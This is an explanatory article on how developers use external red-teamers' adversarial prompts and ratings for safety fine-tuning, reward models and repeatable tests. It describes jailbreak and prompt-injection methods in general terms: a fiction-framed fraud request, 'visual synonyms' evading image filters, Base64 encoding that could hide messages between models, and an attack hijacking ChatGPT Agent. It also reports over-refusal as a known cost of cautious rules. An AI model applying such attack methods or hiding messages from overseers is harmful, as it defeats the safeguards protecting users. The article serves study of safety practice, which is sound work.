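# How adversarial prompts and ratings from external red-teamers are used in safety fine-tuning

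## Red-teaming and safety fine-tuning: the basic terms

Red-teaming an AI model means deliberately trying to make it misbehave to find out where it fails. Much of this work concerns large language models, the programs behind chat assistants, which reply to text with text. Developers pay or invite outsiders to provoke harmful answers and judge the results. Each attempt leaves a written record, and developers can train the model further on parts of that record so that a later version handles similar requests better. This further training is called safety fine-tuning.

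### From language model to assistant

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages by which a language model becomes an assistant. In pre-training, the developer trains the model on a very large amount of text, from which it gains broad knowledge and the ability to continue any passage plausibly. The resulting base model may well continue a question with more questions instead of answering it. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the model to reproduce example answers to given prompts, so that it learns to respond like an assistant, including how to refuse well. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, people judge the model's own responses and the developer trains the model toward the kind they prefer. This teaches the model to favor some answers over others that might also look acceptable.

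RLHF produces far too many responses for people to judge each one, so the developer collects a limited number of ratings and trains a second model on them. A rating is one person's judgement of a response, given as a choice between two responses, a score on a scale, or a yes or no on whether the response broke a rule. The second model, called a reward model or preference model, takes a response and the conversation before it and outputs a number, which is higher for responses that people would probably prefer. Reinforcement learning uses that number in place of a human rating.

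Actual pipelines differ from this outline. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) skipped the supervised stage in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Many developers now add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards answers that a program can check, as in mathematics or code. A program can rarely check whether an answer would help someone commit fraud. Developers also alternate between training and testing until they are satisfied with the results.

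Safety fine-tuning is the part of supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that deals with harmful requests, not a separate stage after them. Its goal is set by the developer's content rules, a written statement of what the model should and should not do. It is often hard to tell from outside how a given company combines these pieces today. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the public and policymakers know little about how developers build and safeguard most of the advanced models.

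### Attackers and attacks

Definitions of red-teaming agree that it involves searching for failures but differ on whether it includes fixing them. NIST (2025), the American standards institute, defines it as a structured testing effort, often using adversarial methods, to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024), in a shorter definition for general readers, describes an organised search, by humans or AI, for the dangers a new system may pose. Neither definition includes fixing the problems found. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) defines red-teaming more broadly, as probing a model for harmful outputs and then updating it to avoid them. Safety fine-tuning is one way to update the model.

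The term "red-teaming" comes from older fields. CSET's *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?*, an explainer from a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that some experts consider attacking a chat model through prompts closer to stress-testing software than to red-teaming in cybersecurity. The label also covers very different exercises. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 exercises and methods. Some engagements lasted half an hour and others two weeks. Participants ranged from crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, to licensed professionals. In some exercises one person both attacked and judged, while in others different people did the prompting, judging and reporting. In 190 of the 228, an automated red-teamer, a model prompted or trained to write attacks on other models, did some or all of the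 work.

An external red-teamer is a person outside the developer's staff, such as a crowdworker, domain expert, contractor or competition entrant. Internal red-teamers are employees. According to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024), internal teams can go first and give baseline guidance on where to look. They can also do work that outsiders cannot, either for legal reasons or because it would expose trade secrets. Outsiders bring knowledge that the staff may lack, of regional politics or medicine for example, and have less of a stake in a good result.

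Red-teamers write adversarial prompts, which are inputs or whole conversations meant to draw a harmful or forbidden response from the model. An adversarial prompt can be a blunt request, though some developers use "adversarial" only for prompts that involve a trick. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which documents a language model, separates direct requests from adversarial ones, in which the user tries to work around the model's safety boundaries to get harmful information.

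A jailbreak is an adversarial prompt that gets a safety-trained model to give help that it was trained to refuse. The term doesn't apply to base models, which have had no such training. NIST defines a jailbreak by the attacker's intent, so its definition includes failed attempts, but the stricter usage covers only attempts that succeed.

The attacker in a jailbreak is the user, whereas in prompt injection it is someone else, who plants an instruction in a web page, file or other material. When a model reads that material while working for an innocent user, the instruction diverts it from the user's task. NIST calls this "indirect prompt injection" and uses "prompt injection" more broadly, for any attack that exploits the combination of untrusted text with instructions from a more trusted party, such as an application's designer. Depending on the source, a figure for "prompt injection" may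 or may not include attacks that users type in themselves.

### One record and its four uses

An invented example shows what an external red-teamer produces. Its set-up follows that of Ganguli and colleagues, with some additions from the documentation that Ahmad and colleagues describe.

A retired bank clerk takes paid tasks through a freelancing site. Before she starts, she writes a one-line plan to try to get help with a fraud by passing it off as fiction. She tells the assistant that she is writing a crime novel and spends two turns on the plot. Then she asks for the exact text message that her con man sends to an elderly victim to get his bank details. She sees two responses. Response A is a complete message, ready to send, with advice on timing. Response B is a general explanation of how such frauds work, with an offer to write the scene without the message. Her instructions are to pick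 the more harmful response, so she picks A, and the conversation continues from there. At the end she rates her success as 3 on a scale from 0 (not successful) to 4 (very successful). She files the conversation under fraud, marks the risk as medium and adds a note on why.

Seeing two responses per turn gives her two chances to elicit a harmful response, and her choice between them also produces a labelled pair. Her score of 3, by contrast, rates the whole conversation and depends on her own idea of harm, because Ganguli and colleagues deliberately left "harmful" undefined.

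Company staff must now decide whether response A broke the content rules, and the record may become evidence for changing those rules. For example, the rules might forbid help with fraud and allow crime fiction but not cover a request that is both. Ahmad and colleagues explain that after a campaign, staff separate the examples that existing rules cover from those that no rule covers. For the latter, they decide whether to write a new rule or change the behaviour they want from the model. Some of these findings have little to do with harmful requests. Red-teamers working on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that can speak, found that it sometimes imitated the user's voice. OpenAI decided that the model should keep to its preset voices, and built safeguards and tests around that decision.

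If the company decides that a ready-to-send message is out of bounds even in a novel, the record can become a training example for supervised fine-tuning. The developer keeps the clerk's conversation up to her last request and replaces both responses with a safe answer, which a person may write or a model may draft under the content rules. A good answer would probably help with the scene, perhaps by showing the con man's patience and the victim's embarrassment, but leave out the ready-to-send message. The developer then trains the model to reproduce that answer. This training uses the clerk's prompt but not her choice or her score.

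The record is also useful as a comparison for the reward model, because her choice supplies the label. She marked A as more harmful, so the reward model learns to give A a lower score than B. No one has to write anything new. But a comparison only ranks the two responses against each other. If both responses had contained the fraudulent message, one in full and one in outline, the outline would have gone into the data as the better answer, even though the content rules forbid both.

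The record can also become a test item. The developer gives the same prompt to each new version of the model, and a person or an automatic classifier checks the response against the rules. Ahmad and colleagues describe red-teamers' prompts as a seed set for such repeatable tests, which cost less and run faster than a new campaign. However, training on a record makes it a less reliable test. A model trained on the clerk's prompt may pass a test on it because it has seen that prompt, even if it has not become better at handling fraud presented as fiction. To learn whether the training carries over to new attacks, the developer needs held-out attacks, which are not used in training.

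### Counting failures in both directions

The usual summary of such tests is the attack success rate, the share of attacks that draw a forbidden response. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, object that the same name covers different measurements. One tester may try each harmful request once, while another may try it several hundred times and count it as a success if any response breaks the rules. A prompt that works once in a hundred tries will almost always fail on a single try and almost always succeed at least once in four hundred. The rate also depends on the judge, whether a person or a program, that decides which responses count as forbidden. A success rate is therefore hard to interpret, and harder still to compare with another, without the number of attempts and some account of the judge.

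Ganguli and colleagues observe that a model can be harmless simply by refusing to be helpful, so a low attack success rate is easy to get if nothing else matters. Over-refusal means refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. If training on the clerk's record causes over-refusal, the model will turn away actual crime novelists who only want a believable villain. Tests that contain only attacks cannot detect this because they include no requests the model should grant. The developers of Beam grade their test requests as clearly harmless, gray-area harmless, gray-area harmful, or clearly harmful. They then count refusals at the harmful end and compliance at the harmless end, which lets them detect both wrongful help and wrongful refusal. Most of the difficulty is in the gray grades, where the clerk's request would fall because it has harmful content inside an innocent frame.

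### Why ordinary conversations are not enough

One reason for a company to pay red-teamers for conversations, even if it already has many from its users, is that harmful requests are rare in ordinary use. Most people want help with a letter or some code, and a sample of their conversations large enough to teach a model to be polite may contain very few attempts at fraud. Bai and colleagues also warn that too strong a focus on helpfulness can lead a model to help people cause harm. They collected their red-team conversations separately from the ordinary ones, with different instructions.

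Ordinary users are also seldom as determined as paid red-teamers. A curious user who meets a refusal will often give up, whereas a red-teamer has the time and a reason to try disguising the request another way. One practitioner in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), a study of people who do red-teaming, called the work a hard exploration challenge, and the paper adds that writing varied attacks takes creativity and labour. Some users are just as persistent, and developers have most reason to worry about them, but evidence from users arrives only after the product's release, when the harm may already have happened.

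Ordinary logs are also harder to label, because when a real user asks for a con man's text message for a novel, nobody at the company knows whether the user is writing one. The clerk recorded before she began that she had no novel.

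## What developers want the data for

Ahmad and colleagues, who described OpenAI's practice in 2024, name four goals for external red-teaming: discovering unknown risks, stress-testing safeguards, adding expert knowledge and getting an independent assessment. Developers can also turn records of the attacks into repeatable tests or training data. OpenAI has written in some detail about the tests but very little about the training.

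### Unknown risks and weak safeguards

Open-ended campaigns suit a model with a new ability that nobody has good tests for yet. The developer gives red-teamers loose instructions and lets them explore. Before releasing GPT-4o, OpenAI gave more than 100 external red-teamers several months with successive versions of the model. They spoke 45 languages and came from 29 countries, according to OpenAI's submission to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, an international scheme for company disclosures. Their work revealed the voice imitation, and the variety of voices and accents in their recordings helped OpenAI test whether the model performed and refused as it should for different speakers.

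Red-teamers also noticed that GPT-4 could encode and decode text in formats such as Base64, a standard way of writing any data as ordinary characters. This ability is harmless in itself, but it might let one model send another a message that people can't read at a glance. OpenAI then tested whether GPT-4 could encrypt or compress a text so that a second model could recover it.

Other campaigns look for ways around existing safeguards. Red-teamers working on OpenAI's DALL-E image generators found that the defences against sexually explicit pictures missed "visual synonyms", descriptions of innocent things that look like the forbidden ones. OpenAI strengthened the defences before release. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, two outside groups spent two weeks testing prompt injection through ChatGPT's connectors, which link it to services such as email. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*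 (2025), the model's safety document, the groups reported 47 findings, ten of them notable. OpenAI changed its safeguard logic and its handling of connectors before release and left some other risks for later. These testers were attacking the whole product, so a finding could come from faulty code as easily as from a badly trained model.

### Expert knowledge and independence

Some answers look dangerous only to a specialist. Scientists helped OpenAI judge how well its o1 models could develop protocols for biological experiments and how they handled laboratory safety. Anthropic's *Challenges in red teaming AI systems* (2024) describes similar work with the organisation Thorn on child safety and with the Institute for Strategic Dialogue on elections. Developers may also lack local knowledge. Anthropic acknowledged that most of its red-teaming took place in English and from an American point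 of view, and it joined two Singaporean organisations in a project that also covered Tamil, Mandarin and Malay. Microsoft now has an External Red Team Alliance of universities, researchers and regional experts. *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (Siva Kumar, 2026) presents the alliance as a way to spot emerging risks.

Developers sometimes ask outside experts to assess what a model can do rather than attack its safeguards. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) separates red-teaming from this "expert probing." For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, biology experts tried their own scenarios on a "helpful-only" model, one trained to answer any request, however harmful. They scored how much the model would help an expert like themselves and how much it would help a novice. A high score shows that the model knows a lot, but not that the released version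 would share it, so anyone who combines these scores with red-team ratings needs to keep track of which is which.

Outsiders can also vouch for a model in a way that employees can't, because they have less of a stake in a good result. But their independence is limited. OpenAI has its third-party assessors sign non-disclosure agreements and offers to pay all of them, though payment never depends on a particular result. Under contract excerpts that OpenAI published, an assessor's work product is confidential and can't be published without the company's written approval. In *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Huo (2026) reported for the American broadcaster NPR that OpenAI and Anthropic were expanding their work with outside evaluators while questions remained about the science and the field's independence.

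### Ratings as evidence for a release

Developers can use red-teamers' ratings directly as evidence for releasing a model. For GPT-5, OpenAI recruited 25 people with backgrounds in defence, intelligence, law enforcement and security, and asked them to seek help with planning violent attacks. Each message went to both GPT-5's reasoning version and its predecessor, o3, and the red-teamer saw the two answers without knowing which model had written which. Red-teamers rated the answers for safety throughout the conversation and gave a fuller assessment at the end. GPT-5 won 65.1% of the comparisons, with a 95% confidence interval of 63.7% to 66.5%. In a similar campaign on biological weapons, with red-teamers who held or were working towards doctorates, GPT-5 won 60.0%. The interval was wider, from 53.2% to 66.9%, so the true lead could be quite small.

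Hiding the models' names keeps people from favouring the newer model because it is newer, though a practised red-teamer may recognise it by its style. A more serious limit is that a comparison only ranks two answers, both of which may be dangerous. OpenAI warned in its *Response to NIST Executive Order on AI* (2024) that red-teaming alone can't quantify how likely a model is to produce harmful content, or how severe the harm would be. Blind comparisons don't require anyone to estimate either, so they leave both unmeasured.

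OpenAI attributes GPT-5's lead on attack planning partly to how much detail each model gave and partly to "safe completions", which trains a model to keep the content of its answers safe. Older training mainly taught models to comply or refuse. In a separate campaign, red-teamers worked with one model at a time and tried to extract the fullest possible answers on ten bioweapons topics. GPT-5 and o3 performed similarly, with o3 often revealing slightly more.

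OpenAI also measured how hard attackers had to work. Nineteen red-teamers with biology doctorates spent ten days attacking GPT-5 through its API. In about 380 hours they reported 46 possible jailbreaks, roughly one for every eight hours of work. OpenAI judged that three of the reports contained specific information of practical use for developing bioweapons, and that its output monitor would have blocked them. Because OpenAI judged the results itself, this evidence is less independent than the blind comparisons.

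### Turning findings into repeatable tests

Ahmad and colleagues' fullest example of turning a red-teaming campaign into cheaper, repeatable tests is DALL-E 3. Before this image generator receives a user's request, a language model rewrites it and can refuse it or remove whatever the content rules forbid. In open-ended testing, red-teamers found gaps around images likely to misinform, jailbreaks for sexually explicit content, and pictures of self-harm. For some of these areas, OpenAI had GPT-4 generate many more prompts based on the red-teamers' own. A GPT-4 classifier then checked whether the language model had refused each bad request or rewritten it sufficiently.

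Developers need to add to red-teamers' examples because expert red-teaming finds a few examples each of many problems, too few to show how common any one problem is. OpenAI described generating more examples of a problem and having people, usually domain experts, label a "golden set" for judging later models. Anthropic reported a similar process for election and national security risks, in which experts first probe the model ad hoc and then settle on standard inputs, and a language model then writes hundreds or thousands of variations.

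Developers can reuse red-teamers' prompts to test later models. To test GPT-5's safety training, OpenAI used prompts from an earlier campaign in which red-teamers with doctorates relevant to biosafety had tried to extract forbidden biological information. o3 avoided an unsafe answer on 82.9% of these prompts, and GPT-5's reasoning version did so on 92.1%. For the remaining 7.9%, OpenAI depends on other safeguards, such as the monitor that screens answers before users see them.

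### Findings that no rule covers

A test needs a correct answer, and sometimes the company hasn't decided on one yet. When GPT-4o imitated a user's voice, nobody had asked it for anything harmful, so a rule about harmful requests didn't cover the case. The imitation was a fault in the product and also created a risk of fraud and impersonation. OpenAI addressed both problems by restricting the assistant to its preset voices, and could then test whether the assistant kept to them.

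The developer decides what is acceptable, though Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders may disagree with the company. OpenAI's staff draw on its usage policies, the categories of its moderation tool and its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. Some of the resulting rules don't concern how a model should answer a single message. The company enforces those by monitoring use and acting against accounts, so a new rule of that kind may not require any fine-tuning.

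Experts also disagree, particularly about biology, where much of what helps a vaccine researcher would also help someone making a weapon. OpenAI worked with experts to identify how people might misuse its models to make biological weapons, then divided biological content into help with weapons, high-risk material with legitimate uses, and low-risk general science. It trained GPT-5 to refuse all help with weapons and to give no detailed, actionable help on topics with both good and bad uses. OpenAI concedes that experts have reached no full consensus on where to draw these lines. It chose cautious rules, and expects the model to refuse legitimate requests more often than it gives harmful help. OpenAI uses the same categories to train the model, run automatic monitors and review suspicious accounts. An expert's advice can therefore change how a developer trains its model even if none of her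 prompts enter the training data.

### What "remediation" covers

System cards often report that outsiders found jailbreaks and that the company dealt with them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for instance, cites a programme of internal and external jailbreak "testing and remediation" as part of the evidence that the model is harder to jailbreak than its predecessor. "Remediation" can mean that the company trained the model on the jailbreaks, but it can also mean several other things.

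The most informative account is OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), which describes joint work with two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute. From May 2025, the UK team searched the biological safeguards of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 for universal jailbreaks, which are attacks that work across many requests. OpenAI gave the team unusual access, including to prototypes of the safeguards, helpful-only models, internal content rules and the written reasoning of the monitor models. They met about once a week, and OpenAI strengthened its safeguards between rounds of testing.

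The team filed more than a dozen detailed reports. Some led to engineering fixes in the product, for example where harmful content could pass in or out without triggering moderation. Others led to fixes in how OpenAI's systems enforced its content rules. Some led to training, but OpenAI specifies that it trained its classifiers, the separate models that check conversations for forbidden content. This may leave the assistant itself unchanged, so it may still produce the harmful answer, which a classifier then stops.

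The American centre's findings had even less to do with fine-tuning. Its team found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent and combined them with an attack that hijacks the agent. The combination worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day, which suggests that it changed the software rather than training the model again.

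Other statements are less specific about how the data is used. OpenAI reports that data from the violent-attack campaign also helped refine "the safeguards and policies in our systems", which may or may not include fine-tuning GPT-5. In *Path to Astra* (2026), a note published just before that model's release, OpenAI promises that a round-the-clock response programme will investigate and address new jailbreaks. Unless a developer names what it changed, readers can't tell whether an outside attack was used as training data or led to a filter, a ban or a code change.

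### How much of the data reaches training

Researchers have trained models on outsiders' attacks, and Ganguli and colleagues published such data from their crowdworker study. There is much less public evidence of this practice for commercial models. The Federation of American Scientists' *How Do OpenAI's Efforts To Make GPT-4 "Safer" Stack Up* says OpenAI measured the risks of GPT-4, released in 2023, largely through red-teaming and managed them through RLHF and other interventions. That summary connects red-teaming with RLHF but doesn't identify which prompts or ratings were used in training. In early 2024, OpenAI wrote that insights from red-teaming "may inform" further training, system safeguards, content rules and tests. By November 2025, it described the purpose of red-teaming as stress-testing safeguards and supplying data for tests, and didn't mention training.

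Developers say more about how they use attacks when a model wrote them. Anthropic described a loop in which one model generates attacks likely to produce a given bad behaviour, and the company then fine-tunes a model on the results so that it resists similar attacks. In November 2024 OpenAI said it was optimistic about using AI to find more mistakes, both to evaluate models and to train them to be safer. It reports training GPT-6 Astra against an automated red-teamer to build resistance to prompt injection.

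One update closely followed an outside finding. Microsoft's red team tested GPT-5 before release and found that it could do better at recognising some situations in which a user seemed to be in mental or emotional distress. In October 2025 OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts, and responses that fell short of what it wanted dropped by 65% to 80%. But OpenAI had already seen similar weaknesses in its own tests of earlier models, so the update can't be credited to Microsoft's finding alone. The drop also doesn't show how much any particular expert's prompts or ratings contributed.

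General descriptions of training data also don't show whether developers train on red-teamers' data. OpenAI lists information that "our users or human trainers and researchers provide or generate", which could include a red-teamer's conversations. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* reviewed nearly identical wording for o3 and o4-mini and found the exact methods of acquiring data "unclearly stated".

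Developers disclose very little about which outside data they train on, how much of it they use, or whether they include the ratings along with the prompts. Keeping the prompts private is reasonable, since a published jailbreak can help people misuse the model. But that risk is a poor reason to withhold totals, because a company could state how many external conversations it trained on, and from which campaigns, without publishing any of them.

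### Why the purpose comes first

These uses call for different red-teamers, so before recruiting, a developer should be able to state what could go wrong, who would be harmed, and who or what would cause the harm. For GPT-4, OpenAI prioritized natural science, cybersecurity, and the risk of models acting autonomously or seeking power. For DALL-E 3, it focused more on misleading images and biased depictions, which require other kinds of experience.

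The purpose also determines which version of the model people should attack. Ahmad and colleagues compare four:

| Version | Useful for | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Before release, without safeguards | Seeing early abilities; first rounds of further training | Hard to use, and unlike the model that users will get |
| Before release, with some safeguards | Testing refusals; later rounds of further training | Still unlike the released model |
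| Before release, with safeguards in the model and around it | Testing filters and monitors | May lack account enforcement |
| After release | Testing everything that real users meet | Problems surface after users have access |

They list further training as a benefit only for the two earlier versions. That fits the pattern of repairs, because a company that learns of a jailbreak shortly before launch can probably adjust a filter sooner than it can retrain and retest the model. Early access also has a drawback for training, because blunt requests may be enough to get harmful answers from a model without safeguards, and a later version may refuse those requests anyway.

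What red-teamers need to record depends on how the developer will use the data. An interface like ordinary ChatGPT encourages exploration, while a data-labelling interface steers people into set tasks and produces more structured data. A conversation and a good note may be enough for discovering a new risk, but training a reward model usually requires comparisons between answers. Developers can't recover those comparisons later if they showed red-teamers only one answer at a time.

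The developer must also divide the prompts between training and testing, since a prompt used in training is no longer a clean test. OpenAI used the universal jailbreaks from the British team both to improve its monitoring system and to measure it. The measurement can show that the system now catches those attacks, but it is weak evidence that the system will catch new ones. Regression tests, which check that an old weakness has not come back, can use familiar prompts, and OpenAI keeps jailbreaks from earlier testing periods for this purpose. To support a claim that the model will resist unfamiliar attacks, the developer needs prompts held out of training. It has to set these aside before using a model to write variations, because otherwise rewordings of the same trick can end up in both the training and test sets.

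## Collecting attacks from outside testers

Once a developer knows what it wants the data for, it has to decide whom to recruit, which model they will attack, how closely to direct them, how long conversations can be, what to record and how to pay. The fullest public account of these decisions is still the study by Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic, which ran from November 2021 to June 2022 and collected 38,961 attacks. Its models are long obsolete, but its instructions, pay rates, data and mistakes are public, and several of its problems have recurred in newer work.

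### Whom to recruit

Anthropic used 324 crowdworkers in the United States. It found 307 of them through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and 17 through the freelancing site Upwork. Crowdworkers are quick to recruit and can write thousands of attacks, but the developer learns little about them. Only 115 of the 324 filled in a demographic survey. About two-thirds of those had a college degree, roughly twice the national share.

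The researchers also didn't know who was qualified to judge which answers. Some workers asked for instructions for making bombs or methamphetamine, and someone who knows nothing about explosives or chemistry can't tell whether the answer would work. The researchers suggested giving such subjects to specialist organisations, or letting workers flag attacks that an expert should evaluate.

Companies hire biologists and security professionals for red-teaming, but the people who build public datasets mostly don't. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* draws on interviews with 22 people who create or reuse red-team datasets, 15 of them doctoral students and three from industry. All had a background in computer science, and none had worked on red-teaming with an expert from outside computing. One said that machines can't reliably judge an answer about making poison gas and that the job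 needs a professional.

A third option is to offer prizes and let people choose to compete. Competitors tend to be more skilled than crowdworkers, but in both groups a few people account for most of the activity. About 50 of Anthropic's crowdworkers wrote roughly 80% of the attacks it collected. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, found that the 50 most active of 464 competitors accounted for about 88% of the activity. A model trained on either collection would mostly learn to handle the kinds of attacks that a few dozen people tend to write.

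Anthropic's researchers repeated their main comparisons between models while controlling for who the attacker was, and the results held. This keeps differences between attackers from skewing the comparisons, but it doesn't make the data more varied. The attacker's identity also matters for testing, because a held-out attack may not be very new if the training set contains other attacks by the same person. Anthropic's dataset gives each worker an anonymous number, so a developer can put all of one person's attacks in either the training set or the test set.

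### Which model to expose

A developer can choose how many safeguards to leave on, and can also have people attack several models and compare them. Ganguli and colleagues used four types of assistant. The plain model had one sample conversation in its prompt and no safety measure. The prompted model had 14, all showing a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. For the rejection-sampling model, the prompted model generated 16 responses and a reward model selected the two least harmful. Anthropic trained the RLHF model with the same reward model.

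Each type came in three sizes, measured in parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. The system assigned workers to models at random and didn't tell them which one they had. They made this many attacks on each:

| Type of assistant | 2.7 billion parameters | 13 billion | 52 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1,151 | 2,587 | 1,414 |
| Prompted | 2,044 | 2,174 | 17,739 |
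| Rejection sampling | 1,445 | 1,263 | 1,273 |
| RLHF | 2,498 | 2,292 | 3,081 |

Red-teamers attacked the largest prompted model 17,739 times because Anthropic used comparisons from those conversations to train the reward model. Anthropic couldn't build the rejection-sampling and RLHF models until people had attacked the prompted one, so the reward model was trained on attacks against a weaker assistant than the models it was later used to build. People may attack a stronger assistant differently, and the 7,871 attacks on RLHF models give some record of how they did.

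### Open or prescribed topics

Workers received instructions to make the AI "behave badly", with a short list of example topics. They were to be creative, avoid obvious profanity and keep to one topic per attack. Because the choice of topic was open, they submitted attacks that a fixed list might have left out, such as subtle attempts to get misinformation and a small group of attacks about animal abuse. In another 916 attacks, workers tried to extract personal information. When reviewers later sorted a sample of 1,000 conversations using 20 topic labels, they often had to choose "Other".

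The open-ended instructions also left gaps in the data. Although the models were trained partly on Python code, the researchers saw no attacks that asked for malicious code. Anthropic's own staff found that the RLHF model would produce offensive material when asked to play a malevolent character, but the released data contains no attacks of this type. The researchers said they could have mentioned code in the instructions but preferred to be less prescriptive, and they were unsure how specific the instructions should be.

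Some organisations prescribe much more. *Organization Matters* (2025) reports interviews with 17 people in China who do red-teaming or work close to it, many of them in-house. One worked at a social media platform, on a team of four that divided a list of keywords among its members and discussed nothing beyond it. Such a list suits a developer that wants many examples under rules it has already written, but it won't reveal harms that nobody listed. Managers can also narrow a campaign. A red-teamer at an outsourcing firm recalled leaders ordering the team to stop its attacks because "they want the blue team [the defenders] to win".

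Earlier reviews of red-teaming had not studied the instructions given to red-teamers, so Feffer and colleagues tested how much the wording of those instructions matters. They took five real sets written for human red-teamers, including Anthropic's, and had a model rewrite each one for three kinds of harm (physical harm, psychological harm and harm to autonomy) at three levels of detail, which gave 45 versions. The detail ranged from just "physical harm", for example, to one specific danger. The same model then wrote 100 attacks from each version and refined them against each of five target models. Of the resulting 22,500 attacks, 20,812 gave usable results. The attacker, the method of refinement and the automatic judge stayed the same throughout.

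The broadest instructions produced successful attacks 18.3% of the time, the middle level 16.1% and the narrowest 17.3%. The rise from the middle level to the narrowest came entirely from psychological harm. For physical harm, success fell as the instructions became more specific, most sharply on GLM-5.2, a well-guarded model, where it dropped from 13.9% to about 5%. Such a model has learned to refuse direct requests for well-known harms, while broader instructions leave the attacker room to find something it guards against less well.

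Instructions with worked examples did better than those without, at 21.7% against 14.4%. Instructions that defined harm did worse than those that didn't, at 15.1% against 18.7%. Medium-length instructions did worse than either short or long ones. These results are weaker evidence than those on detail. The examples and definitions came with the five original texts and the researchers didn't vary them separately, so some other feature of those texts might be responsible.

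A model wrote all the attacks, so the larger uncertainty is whether people would react in the same way. The main patterns reappeared when a more advanced model wrote the attacks, but language models are known to be sensitive to small changes in wording. The finding most likely to carry over to people is that changing the kind of harm named in the instructions shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24 on average, nearly as much as changing the model under attack (about 1.31). So if a campaign finds few failures in some area, its instructions may be part of the reason.

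A higher success rate doesn't always mean better training data. Definitions of harm may discourage some attacks but make the rest easier to label, because attackers and reviewers start from the same idea of harm. Feffer and colleagues measured only how often attacks succeeded.

### One request or a whole conversation

Anthropic asked its workers for four turns per conversation but didn't enforce a limit, and most conversations lasted between one and four turns. Many later datasets contain only single requests. Of the 22 people interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, 19 worked only on datasets of this kind, although some thought conversations were more revealing. A model may refuse a direct request for bomb-making instructions but provide them after several turns that conceal the purpose.

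Single requests are popular partly because a tester can send the same text to any number of models and compare the answers. Conversations are harder to reuse because a later turn often responds to something the first model wrote, and the next model may write something else. A developer that collects only single requests will have no examples of the slower approach that the retired bank clerk used when she spent two turns on the plot of her novel.

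### What to record

Like the clerk, Anthropic's workers recorded a plan, a choice between two responses at each turn and a success score. The dataset also includes the type and size of the model. The researchers also asked how harmful the responses were and how easily someone could act on them, but saw no clear pattern in the answers and didn't report them.

The scores from 0 to 4 clustered at both ends of the scale, with more at 0, and workers reported succeeding about 35% of the time. To check whether others agreed, the researchers had three reviewers score each of 500 conversations with the largest prompted model and 500 with the largest RLHF model. They measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as often as chance would predict. Kappa was 0.32 among the attacker and the three reviewers. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers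 reduced the scores to yes or no, counting 3 and 4 as success, and to 0.55 when they also left out the attacker.

The researchers called this "poor to fair agreement". Part of the gap comes from the scale, since two people can both consider an attack successful even if one rates it 3 and the other 4. Agreement rose further when the attacker's rating was left out, which suggests that people judge their own attacks a little differently than others do. But even three outside readers answering yes or no often disagreed, which is unsurprising because nobody had told them what counted as harmful.

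Definitions would not have settled every case. People interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* described responses that began with a refusal and then gave the harmful answer. Others were unsure whether fictional bomb-making instructions counted as harmful, since the model had engaged with the request but nobody could use the instructions. One researcher struggled with prompts about smoking cannabis, which the law treated differently in his home country and in the country where he worked.

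### What Anthropic's attacks showed

The rejection-sampling models were the hardest to attack, judging by the workers' own scores. The prompted models were no harder to attack than the plain ones. This surprised the researchers, because the same sample conversations had made models less toxic in earlier tests with fixed prompts. People who can adapt their attacks are probably a tougher test than a fixed list of prompts. Safety did not clearly vary with model size.

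Ganguli and colleagues also ran the reward model over every conversation and kept the score of the most harmful response in each. On this measure, the RLHF models became steadily harder to attack as they got larger, and the largest one matched rejection sampling. The other three types showed no such trend. This is the study's best-known result, but the researchers had also used the reward model to select responses for rejection sampling and to train the RLHF models, so both types were bound to score well on it. The researchers acknowledge this for the RLHF models. The workers' scores don't have this problem, and they show no clear benefit from size.

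Rejection sampling also had a drawback, because its responses tended to avoid harm by being evasive. The rejection-sampling and RLHF models were less harmful on average, but both still produced some very harmful responses.

Workers had more success getting the model to give advice on violence than getting it to use offensive language. Among the five most common topics, they did relatively well with unethical but non-violent behaviour such as lying and cheating, perhaps because such requests are less obvious.

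### Reusing other people's attacks

Anthropic published the attacks after weighing the benefits to research against the risk that someone would use them to train a harmful model. Collecting them cost at least $60,000 in payments to workers, and the researchers estimated that engineering and computing raised the total at least tenfold. Few academic groups could afford that, and ten of the 22 participants in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* worked with existing datasets.

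Whoever reuses a dataset also adopts its creators' idea of harm. One participant considered their own dataset representative because it had samples from every category in a published list of risks, thereby assuming that the list was complete. Another, who was building a dataset about stigma, kept only the stigmas that looked reasonable to his team and to people living in the United States. A team elsewhere that reuses that dataset may not know about this choice.

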